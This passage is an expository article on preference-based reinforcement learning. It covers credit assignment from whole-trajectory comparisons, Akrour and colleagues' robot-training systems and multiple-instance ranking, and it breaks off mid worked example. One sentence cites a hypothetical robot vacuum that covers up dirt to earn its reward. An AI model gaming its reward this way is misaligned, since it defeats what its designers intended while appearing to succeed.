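# Tracing Preferences over Whole Trajectories to Sub-behaviours: Credit Assignment and Multiple-Instance Ranking

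## One answer about a long behaviour

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains robots and software agents from comparisons instead of numerical scores. A person watches two attempts at a task and says which was better. A learning program (the learner) gathers many such answers, estimates what the person values, and trains the agent accordingly. The same idea, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became a standard step in building chatbots.

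The person's answer covers the whole attempt, but the person is usually reacting to part of it. Suppose a household robot crosses the kitchen smoothly, fumbles a cup, and carries it back smoothly, and the person says "worse than last time". The learner has recordings of both attempts and this one answer, which doesn't identify the fumble as the reason. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) raised this difficulty in *APRIL* after experiments in training agents from rankings alone. They noted that an expert may like or dislike a run "because of some fragments of it".

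### Trajectories, policies and preferences

In reinforcement learning, an agent passes through a series of states (for a robot, its joint positions and what its camera sees) and picks an action in each. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, which may involve chance. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one run. A sub-behaviour, or fragment, is a contiguous stretch of a trajectory that a person could judge separately, such as a turn or a grasp.

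Ordinarily the agent also receives a numerical reward after each action, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the sum of these rewards. Someone has to choose the numbers, and the choice can be arbitrary. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) describes a medical simulation whose designers set the reward for a patient's death at −60. There is no medical reason to choose −60 over −600, yet the choice can change which treatment the agent learns. Rewards can also encourage behaviour the designers didn't intend. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the hypothetical example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera sees no dirt, and so covers up the dirt.

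A preference is a person's answer, given without numbers, that trajectory A is better than trajectory B, written A ≻ B. People can also compare single states or actions, but Wirth and colleagues consider whole trajectories the least demanding to compare. A person comparing two actions must foresee where each will lead, while a finished trajectory includes the outcome. Comparing whole trajectories makes the learner's task harder, because it must work out which states or actions led to the preference.

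Most learners turn the answers into a utility function, which estimates how much the person values any given trajectory. Unlike a list of answers, it can score trajectories that nobody has watched. Akrour (2024), in *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, describes the usual cycle, in which the learner fits a reward model to the preferences, trains a policy on that model with ordinary reinforcement learning, and uses the policy to produce new trajectories to show the person.

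### The Bradley–Terry model and the sum over steps

People are not consistent judges, least of all when two runs are about equally good. The usual way to allow for this is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. Each trajectory has a hidden utility U, and the chance that the person prefers A to B depends only on the gap between the two:

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(U(B) − U(A)))

This is the logistic function of U(A) − U(B). With equal utilities, the chance that A is preferred is 50%. If A leads by 1 it is 73%, by 2 it is 88%, and by 5 it is above 99%. Christiano and colleagues, in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), compare it to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. To fit the model, the learner looks for the utilities that make the recorded answers most probable. Two 2026 papers still start from this formula.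 *RENEW* uses preferences to correct a learned model of an environment's dynamics, and *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* studies learning from a fixed store of recordings.

A utility for the whole run is enough to rank recordings, but standard training algorithms work from a reward at each step. So most learners outside the language-model field add a second assumption, that a trajectory's utility is the sum of its steps' rewards:

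U(A) = r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + …

Here r(s, a) is the reward model's score for taking action a in state s. Ordinary reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards. Wirth and colleagues found that preference methods of this kind leave out the discount because the person shouldn't have to think about decay. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard design for chatbots, which also drops the sum and gives one score to a complete answer.

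The sum does not always reflect how people judge. It requires that the value of a step depend only on the current state and action, and Wirth and colleagues warn that it goes wrong when the person knows more about the situation than the state records. If a robot wipes a table twice, the second wipe is a waste of time only because of the first. Unless the state includes some trace of the first wipe, no assignment of rewards to single steps can express a person's objection to the second.

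Even where the assumption holds, a comparison does not show how reward is divided among the steps of a run. Rewards of 0, 0 and 3 give a three-step run the same utility as rewards of 1, 1 and 1, so a comparison involving that run cannot distinguish between them. Training adds to the problem by adjusting every step in a run equally. Learners usually fit the rewards through small repeated adjustments, each in the direction that makes the recorded answer more probable. If A won, the derivative of log P(A ≻ B) with respect to U(A) is 1 − P(A ≻ B). Since U(A) is a plain sum, the derivative with respect to the reward of each step in A is also 1 − P(A ≻ B), and for each step in B it is the same quantity with a minus sign. Each adjustment therefore raises the reward of every step in the winning run equally and lowers the reward of every step in the losing run equally, so the smooth walk across the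 kitchen is marked down as much as the fumble.

(That is exact only if each step has its own free number. In a neural network, similar states share parameters, so the pushes mix.) A similar pattern appears in practice. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) plots the rewards that a standard method predicted for stretches of a simulated task called box-close. The curves were almost flat, unlike the task's true reward. The paper attributes this to the Bradley–Terry model, which needs only to put the preferred run slightly ahead. It also cites psychological evidence that people's judgments often rest on a few decisive moments. A sum can represent such a judgment by giving nearly all the reward to one step, but a single comparison does not push the learner towards that solution.

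Varied comparisons can help the learner identify which sub-behaviour the person dislikes. If fumbles keep appearing in losing runs while smooth walks appear in both winning and losing runs, the changes to the walk's score roughly cancel, while the fumble's score keeps falling. This takes many answers, and it fails when something harmless always accompanies the thing the person dislikes. If the robot only fumbles near the window, the learner may penalise being near the window. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report this sort of misattribution as a known weakness of reward models trained on pairwise comparisons.

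### Two problems called credit assignment

Credit assignment means deciding which parts of a behaviour deserve the praise or blame given to the whole. The phrase covers two problems that are easy to confuse.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is known, but the actions that caused it are not. When an agent wins a game after sixty moves, for example, the result doesn't show which moves were responsible. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace this problem back to 1961 and define the task as learning an action's influence on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. They illustrate it with a tiny world that has two possible actions in every state and a reward of 1 for reaching a particular square. The first action alone decides the result. An agent that collects the reward has no information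 about this at the start, but it can find out by playing again with a different first action.

When the feedback is a preference, the learner is not given the reward. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the problem as determining which parts of a behaviour "most contributed to a preference". The answer depends on the person's judgment, so further runs in a simulator provide no information about it until the person comments on some of them. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use preferences between trajectories to form beliefs about credit, expressed as a probability distribution over the rewards of single state-action pairs.

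The two problems can have different answers for the same run. Suppose the robot grips the cup at a bad angle in the third second and the cup slips in the ninth. The person objects to the slip, but the grip caused it. A learner that has discovered that slips are bad has solved the preference problem, and ordinary reinforcement learning can then trace slips back to grips by trial and error. But if the learner instead concludes that carrying cups is bad, it will train the agent not to carry them.

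A preference between two runs is also harder to interpret when they begin differently. The person may prefer one run because the agent acted better or because it started from an easier position. In 2017, Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle preferences between trajectories with different starting states.

Annotated chess games contain judgments of both the part and the whole, so they can be used to check how well one substitutes for the other. As Fürnkranz and colleagues explain, a commentator uses "?" or "!" to judge a single move, and a symbol such as ± to judge a position and so, typically, the entire sequence of moves that led to it. Good moves tend to lead to good positions, but a brilliant move that is the only way to prevent immediate defeat may still leave the player in a bad position, and a player who misses a checkmate may still have a good one. A learner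 that saw only the position symbols would therefore misjudge some of the moves.

### How much one answer can tell

A single answer about a long run gives too little information to identify the sub-behaviour at fault. Suppose a run has five sub-behaviours: the robot crosses the room, reaches, grasps, turns and puts the cup down. The person calls it worse than an earlier run. If exactly one of the five is to blame and each is equally likely, identifying it takes log₂(5), or about 2.3 bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An answer of "better" or "worse" carries at most one bit, so the learner needs at least three answers, even if it chooses its questions perfectly and the person never errs.

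Often more than one sub-behaviour went wrong. If any non-empty subset of the five may be to blame, there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 candidate subsets, and identifying the right one takes nearly 5 bits. With ten sub-behaviours, there are 1,023 candidates.

These figures overstate how much the learner gets from an answer. In the example, "worse" fits all five single culprits equally well, so the answer shows that something went wrong but not where. A comparison also involves two runs, so perhaps nothing went wrong in this one and the earlier run had an unusually graceful turn. People make mistakes too. At a utility gap of 1, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the person will choose the better run 73% of the time, so an answer carries only about 0.16 bits about which run is better.

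Akrour and colleagues also measured their expert's contribution in bits, one per trajectory shown. Akrour says that methods using neural networks as reward models need at least 500 of these one-bit answers, and calls that unrealistic. Credit assignment is surely not the only reason, since neural networks generally need a lot of data, but it is almost certainly one of them.

### Bags and items

In data like this, machine-learning researchers call a group that has a label or a rank a "bag", and its members, which have neither, "items". Suppose a parent packs a lunchbox every morning and hears from the child only whether today's was better than yesterday's. The lunchbox is the bag and the foods are the items. After two weeks, the parent may notice that most of the preferred lunchboxes contained grapes.

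What more the parent can infer depends on how the child judges a box. If the child judges it by the best item, grapes can make up for otherwise dull food. If the child adds everything up, three middling items may beat the grapes. The same reports support different conclusions under the two rules, and the parent may never be able to tell from the reports alone which rule is right.

For a robot, the trajectory is the bag and its fragments are the items. Akrour and colleagues proposed applying multiple-instance ranking, which learns to score items from preferences between bags. Unlike the lunchbox, whose contents are already separate, a trajectory is continuous, so a person or program must first decide where the reach ends and the grasp begins.

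### Where the missing information can come from

One source is an assumption about structure. If the learner assumes that a single fragment decides each verdict, the 31 candidates in the example shrink to 5 without asking the person another question. The additive rule is a similar assumption. Such assumptions take none of the person's time, but if people don't judge that way, the learner may blame the wrong fragments with great confidence.

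Researchers can also show people shorter clips. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, which leave little room for competing explanations of a person's answer but give the person less context. Someone who watches a robot reach for a cup may well be judging how the reach is likely to end, and a sum of rewards over the clip's steps leaves that out. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, instead asked about whole trajectories to limit the errors that arise when a learner has the wrong model of how people form preferences.

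Researchers can also ask the person for more detail, either by having them compare fragments one pair at a time or by having them mark the moment that mattered. Kaufmann and colleagues note that feedback on single steps is much easier to learn from than feedback on whole episodes, but is often tedious or impractical for people to give.

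## Training robots with "better" or "worse"

Between 2011 and 2014, Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, machine-learning researchers in France, built a series of systems that learn robot behaviour from comparisons alone. Their intended application was swarm robotics, in which many small, unreliable robots work together. An engineer may know what the swarm should achieve but not what any single robot should do, and so can't write a reward for one robot or demonstrate its task. Simulators help little, because the computation needed to simulate a swarm grows faster than the swarm, and real robots differ slightly from one another. But the engineer can watch two attempts and tell which was better.

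### The training loop

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, set out a loop of four steps, which the later systems kept with small changes:

1. The robot demonstrates a candidate controller while the expert watches.
2. The expert ranks the new run against earlier ones.
3. The learner updates its utility function to fit all the answers so far.
4. The robot tries out new controllers on its own, scores them with the utility function, and picks one to demonstrate next.

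The fourth step takes none of the expert's time, so the robot can discard many poor controllers that the expert would otherwise have to watch.

In the 2011 version, the expert placed each new run in a ranking of all the earlier ones. From APRIL (2012) onwards, she compared each new run only with the best so far, usually from memory. If she preferred the new run, it replaced the previous best. She therefore had to watch only one new run per answer instead of two, but the best run so far is not always the most informative one to compare against.

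### Controller parameters and behaviour

The controllers in these experiments were mostly small neural networks that turn sensor readings into motor commands. The robot in the 2011 paper had eight infrared sensors and two motors, and its network had 121 adjustable parameters. The learner has to search over these parameters because they are what the robot runs, but they are a poor basis for predicting a person's preferences. The person reacts to what the robot does, and a tiny change in one parameter can alter that completely. A slight tendency to turn left instead of right at an obstacle may send the robot to a different part of the building.

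Akrour and colleagues therefore used a second description, which covers only behaviour. The learner records the robot's sensor and motor readings at every moment and groups similar readings into clusters, called sensorimotor states, so nobody has to tell the robot which features of the world matter. One state might be "wall close on the left, turning right". A list u then describes each run by the fraction of time the robot spent in each state. If it spent half its time in the first state, 30% in the second and 20% in the third, u is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

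The utility function is a weighted sum of these fractions, with one weight w for each of the D states:

U(u) = ⟨w, u⟩ = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w_D u_D

This is a version of the sum over steps, in which each step adds the weight of the robot's current state. The 2011 system finds the smallest weights that score each preferred run at least 1 higher than the run it was compared with, with a penalty for every answer the weights fail to fit.

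The main test was a maze, which the robot had 2,000 time steps to cross. Its sensors reached only six centimetres, so all places far from a wall looked alike. The experiment ran in a simulator for reproducibility, and a program took the place of the expert and chose whichever run came closer to the goal or reached it sooner. The robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average. It needed 140 when the search used the expert's answers directly, with no utility function to filter out bad candidates. The advantage disappeared when the learner fitted its utility function to the network's parameters instead of to behaviour.

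But describing a run by time spent has a drawback for credit assignment, because short events barely register. Suppose the kitchen robot's losing run spent 2 percentage points more of its time fumbling than the winning run, 10 points more beside the window, and 12 points less in the middle of the room. The smallest weights that fit this one comparison are proportional to the differences in time, so the learner penalizes time beside the window five times as heavily as fumbling. Further comparisons can correct this, but the mistake starts out large whenever the decisive moment is brief. The list of fractions also discards order, so a grasp followed by a turn looks the same as the reverse.

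### Expected utility of selection

A state that no demonstrated run has visited gets a weight of 0, so nothing steers the robot towards it. The 2011 system compensated by adding a bonus for runs that differed from earlier ones. In APRIL, Akrour and colleagues replaced the bonus with a more principled rule called expected utility of selection, which Viappiani and Boutilier had studied in 2010 for recommender systems.

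The rule takes into account every set of weights that agrees with the answers so far, instead of a single best fit. Under any one set, the person would choose whichever has the higher utility, the candidate run u or the best run so far, u*. The expected utility of selection (EUS) is the average utility of that choice:

EUS(u) = E_w[ max(⟨w, u⟩, ⟨w, u*⟩) ]

Splitting the average by who wins gives an equivalent form:

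EUS(u) = P(u ≻ u*) · E[U(u) | u ≻ u*] + P(u* ≻ u) · E[U(u*) | u* ≻ u]

Suppose the learner considers two sets of weights equally likely, and the best run so far has a utility of 5 under both. A safe candidate has a utility of 5.5 under both, so its EUS is 5.5. A risky candidate has a utility of 9 under one set and 1 under the other. Its average utility is 5, but the person will keep the old best run if the candidate's utility is 1, so its EUS is (9 + 5)/2 = 7. The learner therefore shows her the risky candidate. If she prefers it, the robot has a much better run. If she doesn't, the robot still has its old best run, and the learner has ruled out one set of weights.

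A more thorough rule would score each candidate question by how good the best available behaviour will look once the person has answered. This requires working out a new best behaviour for every possible answer to every candidate question. Viappiani and Boutilier showed that when people make no mistakes, the pair of options with the highest EUS is also optimal under this rule, and EUS takes much less computation.

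It still required too much computation for APRIL, which had to average over a large, continuous space of weights. APRIL approximated the average by fitting two sets of weights for each candidate, one for the case where the candidate won the next comparison and one for the case where it lost. It then combined the two according to how plausible each looked.

Akrour and colleagues compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward function from an expert's demonstration, on two standard simulated problems. In one, a car must reach the top of a mountain. In the other, the agent chooses a drug dose every month for a year, and a larger dose shrinks the tumour but raises toxicity. Inverse reinforcement learning started with a complete expert run. It found the best behaviour in its second iteration on the cancer problem and after an average of seven iterations on the car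 problem. APRIL, which was given no expert run, matched it after 15 comparisons on both problems.

Fifteen one-bit answers therefore replaced a full demonstration, a striking result for problems of this size. But the answers came from a program that never made a mistake, and APRIL had no way of handling mistakes. For the cancer problem, the program chose the run with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end of the year.

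### Allowing for mistakes

The group learned that it needed to allow for wrong answers when it applied the method to physical robots. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag's *On-board Robot Interactive Training* (2013) presented a system called MAY that does this. Their *Interactive Robot Education*, published the same year, described a closely related system called Interactive Bayesian Policy Search (IBPS).

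Both systems use the same model of error. Let z be the true difference in utility between two runs, U(u) − U(u′), and let δ be a threshold. Then the probability that the person prefers u is:

- 1, if z ≥ δ
- 0, if z ≤ −δ
- 1/2 + z/(2δ), if z lies between −δ and δ

A person with a threshold of δ never misjudges which of two runs is better when the gap in quality between them is larger than δ. As the gap shrinks from δ to zero, her chance of error rises linearly to 50%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, some chance of error remains however large the gap.

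The learner doesn't know δ. It assumes that δ could be anything from 0 to some maximum M, with a fresh value for every answer. Averaging over these values gives the probability that the learner uses:

P(u ≻ u′) = 1/2 + (z / 2M) · (1 + log(M / |z|))

When the gap is half of M, the learner assigns a 92% probability to the right answer, and when it is a tenth of M, 67%. It multiplies these probabilities over all the answers to calculate how plausible each set of weights is. A fixed δ would be riskier, because one unusually bad mistake could permanently rule out the correct weights. Letting δ vary also makes sense if the person changes her mind or someone else takes over.

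Akrour and colleagues proved that mistaken answers have little effect on the choice of the next run. A learner that allows for errors in past answers can choose that run as if the coming answer will be correct, and it loses at most about a twentieth of M in expected utility.

For the real-world test, the group used an e-puck, a small robot with a camera. It had to drive up to a stationary robot with its lights on. The group divided the camera's possible views by hand into 16 states, 15 for combinations of distance and direction and one for "nothing in sight". The robot had five actions, such as driving forward or turning left. After each run of 80 time steps, a person touched its front sensors for "better" or its back sensors for "worse" and returned it to the start. In MAY, touching the sides meant the two runs were about equally good. The group added this option because early runs were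 often equally bad.

The researchers trained the robot from scratch five times, and each time it could reach its target after five answers. They acted as the experts and made some mistakes. In one case, a wrong third answer gave "nothing in sight" the highest weight and sent the robot off course, but the learner recovered after the next answer.

Five answers seem far too few for this problem. With 16 states and five actions there are 5¹⁶ possible controllers, or about 150 billion, and picking out one of them would take 37 bits. But the learner already had a model of how each action moves the robot, so it could plan a route once it valued the target state highly enough. Many different sets of weights lead to the same route. Akrour later stated the general point: a learner doesn't need to know a person's reward function perfectly in order to maximize it. This makes training cheaper, but it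 also means that a robot can succeed while the learner is still wrong about which parts of the run the person liked. (Some of the e-puck's weights rose and then fell during training.)

MAY did worse in a simulated world of 25 squares, where half of attempted moves failed. After 60 answers from a simulated expert, only 75% of the training runs had produced the target behaviour. Akrour and colleagues attributed this partly to a crude numerical approximation and partly to the simulated expert, which took into account how soon the agent reached the goal but not whether it stayed there. They concluded that an expert has to distinguish good runs from very good ones as well as bad from very bad.

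### What happens when the learner expects too many mistakes

The limit M is the learner's assumption about how unreliable the person is, and it may be wrong. Akrour and colleagues tested the consequences with IBPS on a similar grid. They gave a simulated expert a true limit, M_E, and set the learner's assumption, M_A, separately. Each was 1/4, 1/2 or 1, and M_A was never smaller than M_E. With a high M_A, the learner assumes the expert is less reliable and gives each answer less weight.

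They expected the expert's error rate to depend on M_E alone. But with M_E at 1/4, the same expert made more mistakes when M_A was 1 than when it was 1/4, because the learner trusted the expert less.

*Learning with the human in the loop* (Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer, 2015) pointed out that the simulated expert has no feelings. The explanation must therefore lie in the questions the learner asks. A distrustful learner changes its estimates of the expert's preferences slowly, so they stay vague. It therefore tends to show pairs of runs that are close in utility, and people get close pairs wrong more often. With a threshold of 0.25, for instance, an expert errs 10% of the time when the gap is 0.2, but 40% of the time when it is 0.05. The wrong answers slow the learner further. A trusting learner improves faster and can soon show pairs with clearer differences.

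This probably matters for real people too, since the mechanism requires only that close comparisons be harder. The size of the effect is less certain. Mistakes about nearly equal runs are frequent but lose little utility, so the error rate alone overstates the damage. The robot's learning speed depended mainly on the expert's real accuracy and secondarily on how much the learner trusted the expert. Sebag and colleagues reported, though, that in the short run a learner that trusted a mildly unreliable expert outperformed one that distrusted a better expert. Since the experiments never set M_A below M_E, they don't show what happens when a learner trusts an expert too much.

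More recent work has found the same difficulty with close pairs. In *PB²*, Driss, Davey and Akrour (2026) found that existing methods performed substantially worse when simulated evaluators made errors on similar trajectories. To address this, they train a varied population of agents so that the learner can show clearly different behaviours.

### Programming by Feedback

The last system in the series applied the same noise model and selection rule to a wider range of tasks. In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) presented it as a new way of programming, in which the computer proposes solutions and the user only judges them.

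| Task | Answers needed | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the best square in a grid of 25 | about 30 | simulated user |
| Move a Nao humanoid robot into a target posture (13 states) | 10 | presumably a person |
| The same, with 20 states | 24 | presumably a person |
| Balance a pole on a moving cart | 2 | simulated user |
| Keep a bicycle upright | 15 | simulated user |

The Nao, a 58-centimetre humanoid, learned to reach postures such as a raised hand. The paper gives a rule for simulating the user in the grid and cart tasks but none for the Nao. The group trained the Nao task on the physical robot, so a person most likely gave the answers. These figures are averages over only five training runs, and Sebag and colleagues later reported them as 12 and 25.

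The number of answers needed depends heavily on how the learner describes a run. The pole took two answers because the description had only nine features, one of which was almost exactly at the balanced position. Once that feature had a high weight, the learner had little left to find out. The grid took 30 answers, although it looks like the simplest task, because the learner treated the 25 squares as unrelated and so couldn't use what it learned about one square to judge its neighbours.

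Finding a good controller was harder for the bicycle. The controller network had 210 parameters, and most controllers either fell over within 300 time steps or stayed up for all 30,000. Even so, 15 answers were enough when the user made few errors. Wilson and colleagues' 2012 method, which asks about short trajectories, had needed about 20 answers on a simpler version of the bicycle task and about 15 for the pole.

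According to Akrour, current methods that use neural networks as reward models need orders of magnitude more answers than earlier methods that chose their questions actively. Some of the difference comes from choosing questions well, but the early systems also had far less to learn. Their utility functions had a few dozen weights or fewer in most of these experiments, and several of the tasks only required finding one good state and staying there, which would not be enough for a robot to cook a meal.

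Most of the simulated users also applied a fixed rule to the whole run, such as preferring the bicycle that leaned less on average. This makes experiments repeatable, but it leaves out judgments based on one bad moment, like the fumbled cup.

### The proposal to learn from fragments

Akrour and colleagues saw this gap from the start. At the end of their 2011 paper, they noted that the expert may well be judging a fragment of the trajectory, and they suggested treating her preferences as a multiple-instance problem. In APRIL they named a specific technique, multiple-instance ranking, which Bergeron and colleagues had published in 2008. The later papers repeat the proposal as future work, but none of them contains an algorithm for it or an experiment.

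The two 2013 papers also assume that only some of the sub-behaviours in a long run are responsible for the expert's ranking, whereas in the weighted sum every moment of the run contributes to it.

One reason for the change was that, according to Akrour and colleagues, preferences are more informative when the sub-behaviours are better framed. Experts are also more likely to rank long demonstrations wrongly. Wilson and colleagues had dealt with both problems by showing short trajectories, but this requires knowing which starting states lead to informative ones. For a robot learning to pour tea, a clip that starts with the cup in its hand is more useful than one that starts at the door. Akrour and colleagues regarded finding such starting states as the main challenge. With multiple-instance ranking, the robot could still demonstrate whole runs, and the learner would pick out the relevant parts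 afterwards.

The group also expected the technique to make the learner less dependent on where each run begins. A description based on time spent varies with the starting point, because a robot that starts far from its target spends much of the run getting there, however well it drives. The 2011 paper suggested ignoring the first part of each run. Scoring fragments would presumably work better, since a good grasp would get the same score whether the approach was long or short.

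In APRIL, Akrour and colleagues also had the longer-term aim of modular reinforcement learning, in which an agent performs a complex task by combining separately learned skills. They thought preferences over fragments could help define the sub-behaviours themselves and lead towards this aim.

The 2014 paper adds the idea of asking the person directly. Akrour and colleagues observe that a negative answer usually concerns one or a few sub-behaviours in a long sequence. A machine that could identify them might ask, "what is it that you don't like, my dancing or my running?" The researchers expect such questions to speed up learning, and their poster for the paper lists identifying these sub-behaviours among the next steps.

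The earlier example of a run with five sub-behaviours, one of them at fault, supports their expectation. The answer "worse" did not help locate the fault. Asking whether it lies in the first two or the last three yields 0.97 bits of information, and three such questions are always enough if the person answers correctly. But the machine must first divide the run at sensible points and be able to refer to each part in a way the person recognises. "Dancing" and "running" are convenient examples because people already have words for them and can easily see where one stops and the other begins.

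## Multiple-instance ranking, from hydrogen atoms to robot runs

Akrour and colleagues hoped to borrow a technique from drug research. Enzymes in the liver and small intestine break down many drugs before they reach the bloodstream. One of these enzymes, CYP3A4, breaks down nearly half of the drugs on the market. In about half of its known reactions, the step that limits the reaction's speed is the removal of a hydrogen atom. A chemist who knows where on the molecule this happens can try to redesign the drug. Laboratory tests can find the site but are slow and laborious, so Bergeron, Zaretzki and colleagues tried to predict it by computer in *Multiple Instance Ranking* (2008).

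Two hydrogen atoms in a molecule belong to the same group if removing either one leaves the same product. A laboratory test therefore shows which group lost an atom, but not which atom it was. In the terms introduced earlier, each group is a bag and each atom is an item. The learner has to score atoms knowing only which bag ranks above the others in its molecule.

Researchers already had methods for a related problem, multiple-instance classification, in which every bag has a yes-or-no label. A bag is positive if at least one of its items is positive, and negative otherwise. The original example also came from drug research. A flexible molecule can take many shapes, and it binds to its target if at least one of them fits.

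Classification needs one threshold that works for every bag, which doesn't suit the hydrogen problem because the easiest atom to remove from a stable molecule may be harder to remove than any atom in a reactive one. Ranking compares bags only within the same molecule. Ranking also suits preferences, because a person who calls a run "better" means better than the other run, which may have been terrible.

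### The rule and its constraints

Each item has a list of features x, such as an atom's electric charge and exposed surface area. The learner gives each item a score ⟨w, x⟩, the sum of its features multiplied by the weights w. Bag I beats bag J if its best item outscores J's best item:

max⟨w, xᵢ⟩ over the items i in I > max⟨w, xⱼ⟩ over the items j in J

The maximum on the right is easy to remove. If I's best item outscores J's best, it outscores everything in J, so one inequality for each item in J can replace the maximum. The maximum on the left is harder to remove because the best item in I isn't known in advance and changes with w.

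Bergeron and colleagues took their solution from Mangasarian and Wild (2006), in *Multiple Instance Classification via Successive Linear Programming*. It replaces the best item in I with a weighted average of all the items in I, using weights v that are never negative and add up to 1. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so if some average beats an item in J, the best item in I beats it too. And if the best item wins, the learner can find a winning average by putting all the weight on that item, so the two conditions are equivalent. The fitted v also shows which item gets the credit.

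For each item j in the losing bag, the constraint is:

v₁⟨w, x₁⟩ + v₂⟨w, x₂⟩ + … − ⟨w, xⱼ⟩ ≥ 1 − ξⱼ

The left side is the lead of the winning bag's average over item j. The learner wants a lead of at least 1, and ξⱼ is the shortfall, which can't be negative. A shortfall above 1 means that item j scores higher than the average. The learner then looks for the values of w, v and ξ that minimize:

ν × (sum of all shortfalls) + |w₁| + |w₂| + …

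The number ν sets how much a shortfall counts relative to the size of the weights. Measuring that size by the sum of the weights' absolute values tends to set many weights to exactly 0, which Bergeron and colleagues wanted because chemists like models they can interpret.

Each comparison has its own v, but they all share the same w, so the learner can pool evidence across them. If one comparison leaves two items equally plausible, others can change w enough to favour one of them.

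The 2011 robot system applied similar constraints to a description of the whole run, so it had nothing corresponding to v.

### Two alternating steps

The constraints multiply v by w, and the learner has to find both, which makes the problem hard to solve in one go. If either v or w is fixed, what remains is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves quickly and exactly. The algorithm therefore alternates:

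1. Start with equal weights v on all the items in each winning bag.
2. Keep v fixed and find the best w and shortfalls.
3. Keep w fixed and find the best v and shortfalls.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until v hardly changes.

Neither step can increase the objective, because the old values are still available. The objective also can't fall below 0, so it converges. MICA, Mangasarian and Wild's algorithm for classification, typically stopped within ten rounds.

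Convergence doesn't guarantee the best solution. Mangasarian and Wild proved that the final w is the best one for the final v, and Bergeron and colleagues say the same proof covers ranking. But a different pair of v and w may give a much lower objective. The algorithm can't find that pair if getting there means changing both at once or accepting a temporary rise in the objective. Bergeron and colleagues note that other methods could find the true minimum, but they would need much more computation.

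### Results in chemistry and elsewhere

Bergeron and colleagues compared MIRank with multiple-instance classification on seven datasets. They counted a prediction as correct if the right bag was among the model's top two guesses.

| Data | Classification | MIRank |
|---|---|---|
| Drug molecules | 67.1% | 70.9% |
| Four synthetic datasets | 90.8–96.8% | 99.1–99.9% |
| Census, first set of features | 52.8% | 60.3% |
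| Census, second set of features | 46.2% | 57.5% |

These are averages over 32 random splits of the data, each with 60% for training, 20% for choosing ν and 20% for testing. The drug data covered 227 molecules, with 36 features for each hydrogen atom. For the census data, the researchers divided each US state's larger towns into up to nine groups by the first digit of an official code. The model had to predict which group contained the town with the highest median house price.

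MIRank did better on all seven, and each difference was significant at the 5% level. I am cautious about the drug result, though, because the gap was under four percentage points and accuracy varied by about seven points from split to split. The splits also reuse the same molecules, so a standard significance test makes the result look more certain than it is. The synthetic results were almost guaranteed, because the researchers generated those data with a linear score and a "best item wins" rule.

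The main limitation for credit assignment is that all of these tests score only the model's choice of bag. That is enough for a chemist, who doesn't need to know which atom in the group came off because the product is the same. With a robot, however, the goal is to find the right item within the bag. Bergeron and colleagues could have tested this on the census and synthetic data, where the winning town or point is known, but they reported only the model's accuracy at choosing bags.

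Chemists adopted the method. *RS-Predictor* (Zaretzki, Bergeron and colleagues, 2011) applied MIRank to 394 drug-like molecules and found a correct site among the top two guesses for 78% of them. Zaretzki's thesis (2011) extended it to nine enzymes. The thesis reached success rates between 82% and 86% by combining the method with separate estimates of chemical reactivity.

Simpler methods soon caught up. In *Cytochrome P450 site of metabolism prediction from 2D topological fingerprints*, Tyzack, Mussa and colleagues (2014) reached 85% for CYP3A4, on a corrected version of the data, using classifiers that label each atom separately. They describe each atom by the types of atoms around it, so equivalent atoms have identical features and it no longer matters which one the enzyme removed.

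### A worked example with two robot runs

In a hypothetical example, a person watches two runs of a kitchen robot and prefers the first. Each run has two fragments, and the learner receives two scores from 0 to 1 for each fragment, one for smoothness and one for progress towards the goal.

| Fragment | Run | Smoothness | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | preferred | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| b | preferred | 0.2 | 0.8 |
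| c | other | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| d | other | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In fragments a and c, the robot moves gracefully but achieves little. In b, it lurches forward and gets the cup. In d, it is clumsy and makes almost no progress. The penalty for a shortfall, ν, is 3.

The algorithm starts with equal weights on a and b, whose average is (0.55, 0.45). Subtracting c and d from this average gives two constraints:

−0.25w₁ + 0.25w₂ ≥ 1 − ξ_c

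0.25w₁ + 0.15w₂ ≥ 1 − ξ_d

The best solution is w = (0, 4). The average leads c by the required 1 but leads d by only 0.6, a shortfall of 0.4. The objective is 3 × 0.4 + 4 = 5.2. The learner could remove the shortfall with w = (1, 5), but the larger weights would raise the objective to 6.

Next, the algorithm keeps w = (0, 4) and optimizes v. The fragments now score 0.4 for a, 3.2 for b, 0.8 for c and 1.2 for d. Any v that puts at least 9/14 of the weight (64%) on b removes the shortfall and lowers the objective to 4. Suppose the software puts all the weight on b.

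The constraints become:

−0.6w₁ + 0.6w₂ ≥ 1 − ξ_c

−0.1w₁ + 0.5w₂ ≥ 1 − ξ_d

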